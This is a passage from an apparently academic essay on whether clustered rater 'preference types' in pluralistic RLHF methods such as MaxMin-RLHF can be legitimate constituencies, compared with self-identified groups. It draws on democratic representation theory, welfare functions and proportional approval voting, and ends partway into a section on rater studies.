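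Suppose that a blind rater marks down every answer containing a table because the screen reader turns it into a stream of numbers. Another rater marks down the same answers because tables look ugly. The algorithm groups them into a single type, people who dislike tables. A developer might respond with prettier tables, which would satisfy only the second rater. Young cites Susan Wendell's point that when people with disabilities can describe the biases they meet in buildings and in other people's expectations, everyone else learns to see those surroundings differently. An explanation from the blind rater would help the developers see tables differently in the same way, but the rating doesn't include one.

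A better defence of preference types is that they group people by shared opinions. Political parties, which Young says are the usual vehicle for representing opinions, also bring together people who share judgements, often across class, sex and religion. If a party's voters can be a constituency, a shared outlook must be a good enough basis for one. But voters choose their party after hearing what it proposes, and they can stand for office in it or leave it. The problem with preference types is therefore that nobody joins them, not that they are based on shared opinions.

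Luis Felipe Miguel, whose article *Lua Nova* summarises in *Resumos / Abstracts* (2011), argues against Young's idea of a social perspective and wants to put interests back at the centre of the theory of representation. His objection has some force, because a developer could invite a few disabled people to share their experience and then change nothing that costs money. The blind rater wants the problem with tables fixed as well as understood.

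### Choosing who speaks

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the usual starting point for what representation requires. Some of the theorists she examined held that people become representatives when others authorise them to act, while others stressed accountability, meaning that representatives must answer afterwards to the people they represent. Young explains that Pitkin treated authorisation and accountability as aspects of a single relationship. Pitkin also thought it a mistake to choose between delegates, who carry out instructions, and trustees, who follow their own judgement, because a representative has to judge independently while anticipating what constituents want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, theorists of democracy have historically emphasised authorisation and accountability because they concentrated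 on people who hold public office.

Hardly any constituency has a common will, so the lack of one does not show that a preference type can't authorise a representative. Young argues that a constituency usually exists only potentially until the process of choosing a representative prompts its members to act. Because somebody is about to act in their name, people look for one another, organise, discuss what matters to them and press candidates to respond. A metropolitan electoral district may have less of a shared will than an ethnic group.

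Self-identified groups can go through this process because their members know whom to look for. Countries have given such groups reserved seats, places on party lists, councils and commissions. A developer could ask an association of deaf people to elect someone to examine a system before its release. MaxMin-RLHF uses a reward model in place of a representative, and the raters had no part in choosing it.

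Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and other people may accept or reject. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some actual people. A politician who claims to speak for "hard-working families" is offering such a picture, and real families may not recognise themselves in it. In training, the developer is the maker and the reward model is the subject. The object is "raters who like short answers", and the actual people are the raters the algorithm assigned to that type. The audience is the developer's colleagues and perhaps the readers of a technical paper. The raters aren't in the audience, so they can't reject the claim, although Saward considers acceptance by the people concerned central to a claim's legitimacy.

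A further difficulty, as *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out, is that unelected representatives who help to create their own constituency escape both the prior authorisation and the later accountability that elections are meant to provide. A developer who asks an algorithm for two types decides that there will be two constituencies and then builds the model that represents each one. For such cases, some theorists look for other standards, for example whether the representation empowers the people it concerns. To meet that standard, developers would have to make raters better able to act, which a higher average reward doesn't do.

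Developers could design a process for authorisation. They could publish a plain description of each type and tell raters which type the algorithm had assigned them to. They could then show each type's members some answers that the reward model had scored, and ask whether they accept those scores as their own. The members could also elect a delegate. But if the developers collect new data and rerun the clustering, a delegate elected in March may have few of the same constituents in June.

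### Speaking together and changing one's mind

Young argues that political discussion should change what people ask for. Saying "I want this" won't persuade anyone with different needs, so people have to explain why their proposal is fair. They also learn how it would affect others. A representative should be open to persuasion too, and then explain any change of position to constituents.

Grouping people by preference type makes this kind of discussion self-defeating. Suppose the three style-2 raters meet, and two become convinced that style 1 is easier for beginners. They now choose style 1, so the algorithm moves them to the other type, which grows to nine. Maximin over preference types still sets q, the probability of style 1, at 0.5, because it ignores the size of each type. The one remaining style-2 rater now has as much influence as all three had before. If Catholics had the same conversation,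 those who changed their minds would still be Catholics, and whoever spoke for the group would have to take the disagreement into account.

People may also need one another to understand what is happening to them. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, retell the story of Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the term existed. She came to understand her experience after speaking to Lin Farley, who had discussed unwanted advances with students in a seminar at Cornell. Those conversations led Farley and her students to coin the term. Hermeneutical injustice is the wrong of being unable to make sense of an important experience because society lacks the ideas needed to understand it.

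Profiling can keep people in Wood's earlier position. Milano and Prunkl describe "epistemic fragmentation", in which people have little or no access to what others see and experience. Someone who is shown only advertisements for badly paid jobs doesn't know whether everyone else sees the same ones. People then struggle to recognise a new kind of harm, to get those in charge to take it seriously, or to realise that a familiar kind of harm is happening to them.

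But their cases give only qualified support to self-identified groups. In one, researchers found that setting a Google profile to "female" led to fewer ads for highly paid jobs. In another, a US health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used past spending as a measure of health. Women and Black Americans have names for themselves and long histories of organising, yet outside researchers discovered both problems. A recognised identity gave the researchers a category to check, but it did not enable the people affected to see the pattern.

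Fragmentation is worse in some AI systems than in others. If everyone uses the same model, people can post its answers and compare them. Personalised systems make this harder, and raters can't compare their judgements or find out who else is in their type. Developers could give the members of a preference type a voice they now lack by introducing them to one another and letting them write down what they think the type has in common. Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, does part of this by showing participants how their opinions group. The algorithm that assigns people to types would also have to stop reassigning them each time the discussion changed their minds.

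### Removing a bad representative

Accountability is weak even in established democracies, where, Young notes, refusing to re-elect someone is often the only sanction voters have. She proposes adding oversight boards, studies of how policies are carried out, regular public hearings, and criticism from independent civic groups. A self-identified group can use many of these without a developer's permission. Its members can campaign, boycott a product, or announce that the person on the advisory board doesn't speak for them.

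A defender of preference types might reply that maximin training is already more responsive to the worst-off than any parliament or politician, since every round adjusts the system in favour of the worst-off type.

But the algorithm responds to a score, and people need accountability most when the score is wrong. The reward models' scores never reflected the harm that the dietary advice did to group B. Further rounds of training would not remove the danger, because the algorithm would be correcting for something else. Someone has to be able to tell the developer that the measure is wrong, and to impose consequences if the developer ignores them.

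The members of an inferred type can do little to protest except stop rating, which could make their position worse. Mukherjee and colleagues found that MaxMin-RLHF already serves small types poorly because it has too little data on them. If half of a small type stopped rating, the developer would have even less data on that type and might mistake the protest for ordinary staff turnover.

A developer could give each type's delegate the power to delay a release, or promise a public hearing whenever a type's results fell below some level. Both are real sanctions, and the mathematics allows them. They would need each type's membership to last from one release to the next, since newcomers can't easily judge whether a delegate kept promises made to earlier members.

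### Disputing the label

People can't object to a classification until they know about it. Milano and Prunkl list three common obstacles: people may not know they are being profiled, they may have no way to see the profile, or they may be unable to interpret it. The health-care patients didn't know that an algorithm was involved, and raters in MaxMin-RLHF are in much the same position.

If a developer removed all three obstacles and told a rater, "You are in type 2," it still isn't obvious what would count as a mistake. If the type is defined by similarity of recorded choices, the assignment is correct as long as the arithmetic is. The rater can still say that the choices were careless, or that they reflect a dislike of one badly written example. Developers could address that complaint by letting people correct their answers or edit a written profile, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest for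 their value profiles. But a rater might also object to the division itself, because using only two types hides differences that a third would show. Editing one's own profile wouldn't resolve that objection, because the number of types is a single decision that applies to everyone.

A right to move between types can destroy the protection that the types were supposed to provide. Suppose that four of the seven style-1 raters move to the style-2 type. The style-2 type now has seven members, and their average utility is (4q + 3(1 − q))/7, or (3 + q)/7. The three raters who stayed behind average q. Both averages rise with q, so maximin sets q to 1, and the original style-2 raters get nothing. A developer could prevent this by running the clustering algorithm again, but that would return the four to their old type and so cancel their right to move. Letting people correct their answers, or withdraw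 from the types altogether, seems safer than letting them pick a type.

Publishing the descriptions could also change how raters behave. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people who learn what puts them in a category may interpret their own behaviour in its terms and start to act accordingly. Raters who read that they belong to "people who value directness" might become more direct. This could turn an aggregate into something closer to a social group, but the next round of ratings would then partly reflect the previous round's description.

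With a self-identified group, people at least know what the label means and can say that it doesn't apply to them. But Andrus and Villeneuve note that some platforms collect sensitive details from users and then disregard those details when making decisions. A person's own answer may also be the wrong evidence for some purposes. Landlords who discriminate by race act on the race they perceive, which can differ from the race an applicant puts on a form, so an audit that uses only self-classification could miss that discrimination.

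### The failures of self-identified groups

A group can have a name without having a representative its members chose. Developers who want to consult "the Muslim community" will probably contact an organisation that already has an office and a press officer. Its leaders may have appointed themselves. *Self-Authorized Representatives* considers whether such leaders can help to include those affected by a decision, or whether they may harm democracy. Both seem possible. A campaigner may raise an issue that elected politicians have ignored, but may also be hard to remove when most of the group disagrees. Young similarly argues that direct democracy often gives power to arrogant talkers whom nobody selected, which is one of her reasons for preferring formal representation, with public rules about who may speak for whom.

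Groups can also silence their own members. Young, drawing on Elizabeth Spelman and María Lugones, warns that attempts to define a common identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and marginalize others. Every social group contains people who also belong to different groups. Men differ in class, race and religion, and Muslims differ in sex and nationality. In the example of the ten raters, a spokesperson for group A could accurately report that A preferred style 1 while leaving out the two members who liked style 2.

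Some people reject the label itself. Young's examples include women who do not particularly identify with other women, and French people who regard the search for a French identity as dangerous nationalism. Labels may also be too crude or too rigid. Andrus and Villeneuve point to efforts in health and education to separate the populations that American statistics combine as "Asian American and Pacific Islander", since the combined figure can hide the groups that are doing worst. They also cite critics who see queer identities as continually developing, so that a permanent database entry misdescribes them even if it was filled in carefully.

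Several writers think that politics based on such groups is a mistake, and Young answers three versions of this criticism. Jean Elshtain fears that citizens who retreat into fixed identities stop talking to one another and just compete. David Miller accepts some special representation for excluded groups, but thinks citizens need a common national identity to trust one another enough to make claims of justice. Todd Gitlin and David Harvey, writing from the left, complain that attention to race and sex divides people who should unite against economic inequality.

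Young replies that powerful groups often get to define the common good and mistake their own experience for everybody's. People then have to speak as workers, women or Muslims to show what the supposedly common policy leaves out. She argues that most such movements want equal treatment and inclusion, and give reasons they expect outsiders to accept. She admits that including more groups may slow decisions and reveal conflicts that discussion can't settle. Her reply seems right about movements that offer reasons, but it doesn't help a group whose leaders only bargain for a larger share.

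Elshtain's objection applies more strongly to preference types. Under maximin, members of a type receive their share without having to explain themselves to anyone, and they have no occasion to hear why others might find the result unfair. This is closer to the selfish interest-group politics Elshtain describes than anything Young defends is.

Collecting identity data carries risks that collecting ratings of writing style mostly doesn't. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how details such as country of birth and spoken language can help someone infer a person's immigration status, which in the United States can lead to detention and deportation. Data is also used for purposes its subjects never agreed to. In 2019, the US government built a tool from demographic and criminal records to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and in March 2020 officials began using it to decide whom to move to home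 confinement during the pandemic. After news came out that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer users disclosed it. The groups with the most reason to fear exposure may therefore be the least willing to identify themselves, and a developer who relies on volunteers will then have the poorest data on them.

Inferred types don't fully avoid this danger. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a system can treat people as members of a demographic group by matching patterns of behaviour, even if the group isn't named in the data. Enough ratings of answers about prayer, abortion or immigration might reveal a person's religion or politics. The person would not have disclosed this and might never learn that a developer could work it out, whereas someone asked directly can at least refuse to answer.

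Many kinds of discrimination stay hidden without identity data, and Andrus and Villeneuve don't conclude that developers should stop collecting it. They want people to know who will use their data and for what, to receive updates as the uses become clearer, and to be able to withdraw. They also suggest starting from what the affected community says it needs, and point out that small qualitative studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a large database. For example, a developer could interview twenty screen-reader users about tables without recording which other users are blind.

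### Rehfeld's permanent, mixed constituencies

Both kinds of group rest on the assumption that people who are alike in some respect should share a representative. Andrew Rehfeld rejects this assumption in *The Concept of Constituency* (2005), which is about national legislatures. He defines a constituency as the set of people whose votes are counted together to elect a representative, and argues that constituencies should by default be permanent, involuntary and internally diverse. One way to achieve this would be to assign each citizen at random, for life, to a constituency drawn from the whole country.

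Permanence keeps the same people together from one election to the next, so the people who judge a representative's record are the ones who chose that representative. If membership is involuntary, nobody can leave after losing an argument or move in to take over someone else's seat, as the four style-1 raters did. Diversity gives representatives a reason to look for policies they can defend to all sorts of people, because a representative whose voters all want the same thing has little need to think about anyone else.

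Neither preference types nor self-identified groups meet all of Rehfeld's criteria that a constituency be involuntary, permanent and diverse, although self-identified groups come nearer. Preference types are involuntary, since raters have no say in where the algorithm puts them. But they are permanent only if a developer freezes them, and the algorithm makes each one as uniform as it can. Self-identified groups last longer and usually contain a wide range of opinions, but their members all share the feature that defines the group and can often decide whether to claim it.

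His alternative has a drawback, which the ten raters illustrate. If we divide them at random into two groups of five, there is a five-in-six chance that two of the style-2 raters will be in one group and the third in the other. The group averages are then (2 + q)/5 and (1 + 3q)/5. Both rise with q, so maximin over these groups sets q to 1 and the style-2 raters get nothing. It sets q to 0.5 only if all three are in the same group. Large random groups would each almost certainly resemble the whole population, so comparing them would reveal no unfairness.

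This suggests that the unit of fairness and the constituency can be different sets of people, though it doesn't refute Rehfeld, who isn't proposing maximin over random groups. A developer should compare groups that differ sharply, as preference types do, to find out whom a system disappoints. Mixed groups with a lasting membership may work better for choosing and removing the people who oversee the system. A developer could recruit a mixed panel for several years, show it how the system treats each preference type and each self-identified group, and let its members question the results. The style-2 raters would then need to persuade others on the panel that they deserve something, instead of automatically receiving half the answers. They might fail, so the panel would need rules that guarantee them a hearing.

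### Groups inferred from social position

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, propose inferring groups from the way a society separates people rather than from people's tastes. They start from a dilemma: a system that ignores race will learn and repeat existing inequalities, but one that uses racial labels helps to preserve categories that governments and institutions created to rank people.

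The labels are also less reliable than they look. In a well-known audit of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, investigators took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which had marked 343 cases as "Other". Few people asked how the sheriff's staff had chosen the labels. Benthall and Haynes recommend that every racial label carry a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. Such notes would help with any rater dataset that mixes people's own answers with other people's guesses.

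Sociologists often measure segregation with an index of dissimilarity,

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are their totals. If one of two districts holds 80% of the white residents and 20% of the Black residents, D is ½(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A value of 0 means that both groups are spread in the same way, and 1 means that they share no district. The index only works if someone has already sorted people by race, which is what Benthall and Haynes want to avoid.

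Their alternative works as follows.

1. The developer describes each person by features connected with how others assign race, such as physical appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. The developer adds up the features of everyone in a district and normalises the result, so that each district has a profile.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most, finds the combination of features on which the districts differ most.
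4. The developer scores each person on that combination and uses a cut-off to divide people into groups.
5. A fairness method then compares these groups in place of racial categories.

A second version uses social ties instead of districts. It adds together the features of each connected pair of people and finds the combination of features that varies most across pairs.

Benthall and Haynes neither built nor tested the design, and the version for social ties, as they sketch it, can overlook a completely isolated minority. For a trait that half the population has, spread evenly, the sum for a connected pair has a variance of 0.5. For a trait that 10% of people have, if they associate only with one another, the variance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36. If the two traits are unrelated, the method would pick the evenly spread one. Rescaling the traits to equal variance beforehand would correct this,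 since any difference between the sums' variances would then come from segregation. The district version is less vulnerable, because an evenly spread trait averages out in a large district.

The proposed groups would be closer to Young's structural groups than preference types are. People whom a society keeps apart are likely to meet similar obstacles and to know things about that society that others don't. Many would be neighbours or friends, so they could compare experiences much more easily than four strangers in a latent cluster. Benthall and Haynes also see it as an advantage that the method might detect segregation that nobody has recognised politically. Someone in such a group could have a serious grievance and no name for it, as Carmita Wood did.

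The members would still need to learn that they were in the group before they could authorise anyone or dispute the cut-off. The method also requires facts about people's looks, origins, homes and friends. Collecting these from a pool of raters is more intrusive than asking about ethnicity and letting them decline to answer. The developer's choice of features limits what the method can find. It would miss Group B's medical condition unless the condition affected where B's members lived or whom they knew. A developer who found an unexpected divide could tell the people on the worse-off side what the data showed and ask whether they recognised it.

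## What welfare functions and voting axioms imply

A developer who has divided the same raters in several ways has to turn the results into one decision about training. Economists make such decisions with a welfare function, a formula that combines how well everyone does into a single score. Maximin is an extreme case that ignores everyone except the worst-off. Another family of welfare functions lets the developer choose how much extra weight to give the worse-off. It also allows an exact comparison between counting groups and counting people.

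### Power means over groups and over people

Suppose that group g makes up a share w_g of the population and has an average utility of u_g. The population-weighted power mean is

M_p = (Σ w_g · u_g^p)^(1/p).

When the parameter p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the worse-off more weight, and the formula approaches maximin as p approaches minus infinity. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean. The developer can take the same mean over individuals by treating each person as a group of one.

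For any p below 1, the mean over groups is never lower than the mean over individuals, by Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends downwards, as the square root does, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average. Take p = 1/2 and a group in which half the members have a utility of 1 and half have 0. The average of their square roots is 0.5, but the square root of their average is 0.71, so replacing each member's utility with the group average raises the score. When p is negative, the curve bends upwards, but the final power of 1/p reverses the order, so the result still holds. The two means are equal when all members of each group have the same utility.

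Grouping therefore hides inequality inside groups. Among the ten raters, seven prefer style 1 and three prefer style 2, and q is the probability that the system uses style 1. At q = 1, seven people have a utility of 1 and three have 0. With p = 1/2, the mean over individuals and the mean over preference types are both 0.7², or 0.49. The identity groups A and B have average utilities of 2/3 and 3/4, so the mean over identity groups is (0.6√(2/3) + 0.4√(3/4))², or about 0.70. The ordinary average is also 0.7, so the extra weight for the worse-off has almost no effect when applied to identity groups.

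The best q also differs between preference types and groups A and B. Over preference types, it satisfies q/(1 − q) = (7/3)^(1/(1 − p)). At p = 1/2, the best q is about 0.84 and the score is 0.58. Over A and B, the best q is 1 for every p, because both groups' averages rise with q.

| p | Best q over preference types | How often style-2 raters get their style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 0.84 | 16% |
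| 0 | 0.70 | 30% |
| −1 | 0.60 | 40% |
| −∞ (maximin) | 0.50 | 50% |

At p = 0, each side gets its preferred style in proportion to its size. A developer who thinks three people should have some influence, but less than seven, can therefore keep the preference types and drop maximin.

Preference types give the right answers here because they stand in for individuals. That is useful, but it is a much weaker role than being a constituency, and it depends on what the developer measures. Suppose someone does measure the harm that the dietary advice does to the four members of B. With q at 0.5, six people have a utility of 0.5 and four have 0.1. At p = 1/2, the mean over individuals is now 0.30, as is the mean over A and B, while the mean over preference types is 0.34, so the identity groups are now the accurate stand-in for individuals.

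A developer could use individual utilities instead of stand-ins, but with so few comparisons from each rater, errors in the estimates look like inequality. If everyone's true utility is 0.5 but the estimates are 0.25 for half the people and 0.75 for the rest, the power mean across individuals at p = 1/2 is 0.47 instead of 0.5. Pooling similar people reduces this error, which is a statistical reason to use types whether or not anyone owes them anything.

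### Splitting and merging groups

Under population weights, splitting a type into two parts that fare alike leaves the score unchanged, because the weights of the parts add up to the original weight. Splitting a group whose members fare differently never raises the score, and merging groups never lowers it. A developer who wants to report a high score therefore has a reason to use a few broad groups. For example, treating all ten raters as one group raises the score at q = 1 from 0.49 to 0.70 with no change to the system.

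Giving every group equal weight, whatever its size, leads to the problem that Wu and Bodhwani noticed, which can be large. With two preference types and p = 1/2, the best q is 0.5. Suppose the algorithm splits the three style-2 raters into two types because one of them also dislikes headings. Style 2 then has two-thirds of the weight and the best q falls to 0.2, so three raters out of ten get their preferred style 80% of the time. If the algorithm splits the style-1 raters instead, the best q rises to 0.8. Maximin is safe from such splitting because the lowest average doesn't change, but merging types can still make it fail.

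Voting theorists face a similar choice when they allocate seats. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, give an example with ten seats and five groups of 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 voters. A proportional committee could have 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 members from these groups, while a committee chosen for diversity could have two from each. They think extra seats for small groups make most sense when a committee's purpose is to discuss issues and it should hear many opinions. The European Parliament also favours smaller member countries in this way.

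Giving small countries extra weight works partly because nobody can quickly split a country such as Malta to win more seats, but a developer can split an inferred preference type by changing one setting. Self-identified groups can also split, but they have to do it in public, where others can object. Giving each group equal weight therefore seems defensible only where the developer doesn't control the group boundaries, so weighting by population is safer for inferred types.

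### Protecting groups that nobody has named

Some voting rules protect minorities without a list of groups. Suppose n voters each approve as many options as they like, and k of the options will go on a final list. If the voters share the k places equally, any n/k of them have a fair claim to one place. Justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to cohesive groups, which are sets of voters who all approve some option in common. In every cohesive group of at least n/k voters, at least one voter must approve something on the final list.

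Suppose the ten raters choose three standing instructions for the system. A's six members all approve the same three instructions about formatting. B's four members approve only one, which tells the system to ask about medical conditions before it gives dietary advice. If the developer picks the three instructions with the most approvals, all three will be about formatting. But n/k is 3.33, so B's four members are a large enough group for justified representation to apply. Since they approve only the medical instruction, it must be on the list. The developer can apply this rule without knowing that B exists or what its members have in common.

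Rules that use named groups can also fail the same people. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with twelve users in two named groups of six, where three of five comments must be chosen. One comment is popular only in the first group, and another only in the second. The other three are liked by the same two people, one from each group. A maximin rule ranks each comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it less, so it picks these three, and the other ten users like none of the chosen comments. Justified representation requires choosing both popular comments.

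Revel and colleagues also tried the idea on comments about campus protests from Remesh, an online platform for collecting opinions, choosing eight comments for each of ten questions. When they ranked comments by approval across the left, centre and right, as participants described themselves, 15% of people approved of none of the chosen comments. Adding justified representation cut this to 4% and improved representation for all three political groups on every question, without using their labels. The original ranking's score was on average only 1.06 times the new one. However, participants voted on few comments, and Remesh predicted the rest of their votes.

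One person can belong to dozens of cohesive groups, so no algorithm has to decide which type anyone is. Revel and colleagues add that people who approve the same comment at least have a reason to count as a group, unlike some combinations of age, race, religion and education that fairness researchers protect. But the developer still sets k, the number of instructions. With two instructions instead of three, a group needs n/k = 5 members, so B's four members lose their claim.

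The rule requires a representative for only one member of each cohesive group because giving one to every member can be impossible. In an example from Lackner and Skowron's book, twelve voters choose three of four candidates. Each candidate has four supporters, which is enough to claim a place, and two of those four support nobody else. Giving every member of every cohesive group a representative would therefore take all four candidates, but there are only three places.

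A stronger condition, extended justified representation, takes account of group size. If at least ℓ × n/k voters approve the same ℓ options, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ options on the final list. Proportional approval voting satisfies this condition. Under this rule, each voter contributes 1 point for the first option on the list that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins. Suppose 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, one approves e, and there are three places. The list a, b, c scores 121, the list a, d, e scores 100, and the list a, b, d wins with 132.

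This calculation doesn't use groups. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows roughly like a logarithm, so the rule is close to the power mean over individuals at p = 0. If the ten raters were filling ten places with answers in their preferred styles, the rule would choose seven in style 1 and three in style 2, which matches the q of 0.70 in the table. The rule protects groups that nobody has named because it counts each person's second and third successes for less than someone else's first. Philosophers who think only persons have claims could therefore accept this way of protecting groups.

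Lackner and Skowron point out that such a rule equalises satisfaction, not power. In one of their examples, six voters fill twelve places. Three voters agree on three candidates, and each also likes one candidate of their own. The other three voters each like three candidates of their own. Proportional approval voting elects the three shared candidates and all nine that the other three voters like, so everyone gets three candidates they like. But the first three voters are half the electorate and have decided only a quarter of the seats. Rules that give each voter the same imaginary budget to spend on candidates fill half the seats with candidates the first three voters like. A constituency usually claims a share of power, so equal satisfaction wouldn't be enough for it.

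Incomplete voting is also a practical obstacle. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, report that participants in an online consultation about ride-sharing in Taiwan voted on an average of about 5% of the 197 comments. Suppose two comments will go on the list, half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve comments 2 and 3. Justified representation requires comment 1. But if nobody votes on more than one comment, all three show 50% approval and can't be told apart. Fairness to unnamed groups therefore still depends on which comments each person is asked about. Halpern and colleagues prove that choosing these comments in advance can require an impractical number of voters, while choosing them based on earlier votes needs far fewer.

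### Writing the options as well as choosing them

All these rules choose from a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new ones. Participants describe their views in their own words, and the process produces k statements that together represent them. Each statement must represent about n/k of the n participants.

It aims for balanced justified representation. This requires a way to match the n people to the k statements, about n/k people to each, so that no group of at least n/k people can make a certain complaint. A group can complain if some possible statement would give every member at least a certain level of satisfaction, while every member is below that level with the statement they got. The possible statement can be anything someone could write, even if nobody has proposed it.

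With 100 people and five statements, the process works like this:

1. The language model looks for the statement whose 20 keenest supporters are as satisfied as possible, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
2. The process matches those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the people who are left, until it has five statements.

To see why this works, take any 20 people who would all rate some statement as excellent. Just before the process first sets one of them aside, all 20 are still available, so it could choose that statement. It must therefore choose a statement that the 20 people it matches, including the person set aside, rate at least as highly.

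The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings perfectly. To test the method when these assumptions may not hold, Fish and colleagues collected views on abortion policy from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and showed them to a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said the statement they were matched with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below the middle of the scale. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one topic.

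The people matched to a statement are still an inferred group, but they can read the statement and say that it doesn't represent them, which raters can't do with a reward model. They have no way to meet or to replace the statement later.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, made the method more practical in two ways. First, they replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a group's share of the words reflects its share of the people. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a summary with one sentence for each opinion would satisfy ordinary justified representation but badly mislead readers. The balanced version gives the majority opinion nine-tenths of the space. Second, they allowed for mistakes by the language model and proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as those mistakes grow.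 Their system, built on GPT-4o, did better than four simpler methods on drug reviews and an online deliberation about city improvements.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

For developers who do want to name groups, the scheme Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026 offers a guarantee to every group at once. They define a group's distortion as its welfare under its best fixed mix divided by its actual welfare, so a distortion of 2 means the group gets half the welfare that mix would have given it. The algorithm keeps a separate mix for each group, blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to, and adjusts the groups' mixes after each comparison.

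The guarantee depends on how closely people's choices follow their utilities. If s measures this, and utilities run from 0 to 1, then with enough data no group's distortion exceeds

(s/2) × (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1).

This is about 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.07 when s is 4, so a group gets at least 92% of its best possible welfare in the first case and 48% in the second. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer. Someone who always picks the better answer leaves the same record whether they care a little or a lot, whereas occasionally picking the worse one suggests that the two were close. No method can guarantee more if the facts about users reveal nothing about their preferences.

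The limit is much better for like-minded groups. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the system is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. Preference types would be ideal in this respect, but the system has to identify each user's groups from information other than the comparison data. The scheme therefore can't use a cluster that exists only in that data.

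A group whose members disagree can have a perfect score even if some of them get nothing. If the system gives all ten raters style 1, A and B each get their best fixed mix, so both have a distortion of 1, the perfect score. The three raters who prefer style 2 have no protection unless someone names a group that separates them from the others.

Overlapping groups can also make the results look better than they are. Brodkey and colleagues imagine three equally common kinds of user who all want the same answer, with one group made up of the first two kinds and another of the last two. If only the second kind gets the answer, each group gets half of what it could have had, but the population as a whole gets a third, because the well-served users count in both groups. A developer can guard against this by adding a group that includes everyone.

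In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups themselves, after looking at the tastes of 375 people whom they then left out of the analysis. They chose people aged 45 and over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home, along with the whole sample. Respondents who didn't answer a question, such as the one about gender, belonged to none of the groups based on it, so people who keep such facts private lose that protection. The worst-served group's distortion fell from 1.28 to 1.08, but serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the improvement came from undoing harm that the method without groups had caused.

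### Honest ratings, common scales and missing options

These results assume that people report their true preferences, but people can sometimes gain by misreporting them. Suppose six raters choose two instructions by proportional approval voting. Two approve x and y, three approve x and z, and one approves only x. If everyone is honest, x and z win. If the first two both hide their approval of x, they seem less satisfied with that result than they are, and the winners become x and y, both of which they approve. If only one of them hides it, the two results tie. Misreporting therefore works best for people who can coordinate, which members of a self-identified group can do, unlike strangers in a latent cluster.

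Every power mean except the one at p = 0, including maximin, is sensitive to the scale of each type's rewards. Suppose the style-2 reward model gives scores a quarter as large as it should. At p = 1/2, the best q rises from 0.84 to 0.96, so the style-2 raters lose influence. Under maximin they gain influence from the same error, because q falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Brodkey and colleagues had to assume that each step on a five-point coffee rating is worth the same to everybody. Approval votes avoid most of this difficulty, but they can't distinguish someone who finds the dietary advice tedious from someone who finds it dangerous.

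No formula determines who counts as a voter, either. Revel and colleagues ask whether a platform should count all its users or only those who saw a post, and the value of n/k depends on the answer.

The list of options is the most serious limit for B's members. If it has no instruction about medical conditions, the four may approve nothing in common. They would then not be a cohesive group, and a selection that ignores them could fully satisfy justified representation. The statements in Fish and colleagues' process could mention the condition, but only if a participant brought it up or the language model happened to generate it. An open question at the end of each rating task would give the four a chance to mention it, if they had worked out what was making them ill.

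## Rater studies: which groups predict what people prefer

Preference types matched the ten raters' tastes exactly, but only because the example gave each person just one of two tastes. Real raters disagree about many things, and their past choices, age, religion or politics might each predict what they will prefer next. Researchers usually compare these predictors by giving a model some information about a rater and checking whether it predicts unseen ratings better.

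### Value profiles and clusters

Sorensen and colleagues made this comparison on six datasets. OpinionQA, a survey of US political opinion, has about 10,000 respondents and 77 questions. In another dataset, 864 people judged whether online comments were hate speech, and in DICES, 160 people rated conversations with a chatbot for toxicity. ValuePrism contains moral judgements, but its "raters" are 4,500 written values, rights and duties rather than people. The two smallest datasets are one on British political opinions and PRISM, in which about 1,400 people chose between chatbot replies. PRISM most resembles the data used to train a reward model, but it supplied only 8,000 ratings, so its results are noisy. The firmest findings therefore concern politics and toxicity, and are weaker evidence of which chatbot replies people prefer.

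A language model (the encoder) infers each rater's value profile from some of their ratings, and its prompt allows speculation. A second language model (the decoder) uses the profile to estimate how likely the rater is to give each possible answer to a new question. The researchers trained the decoder on half the raters and tested it on the other half.

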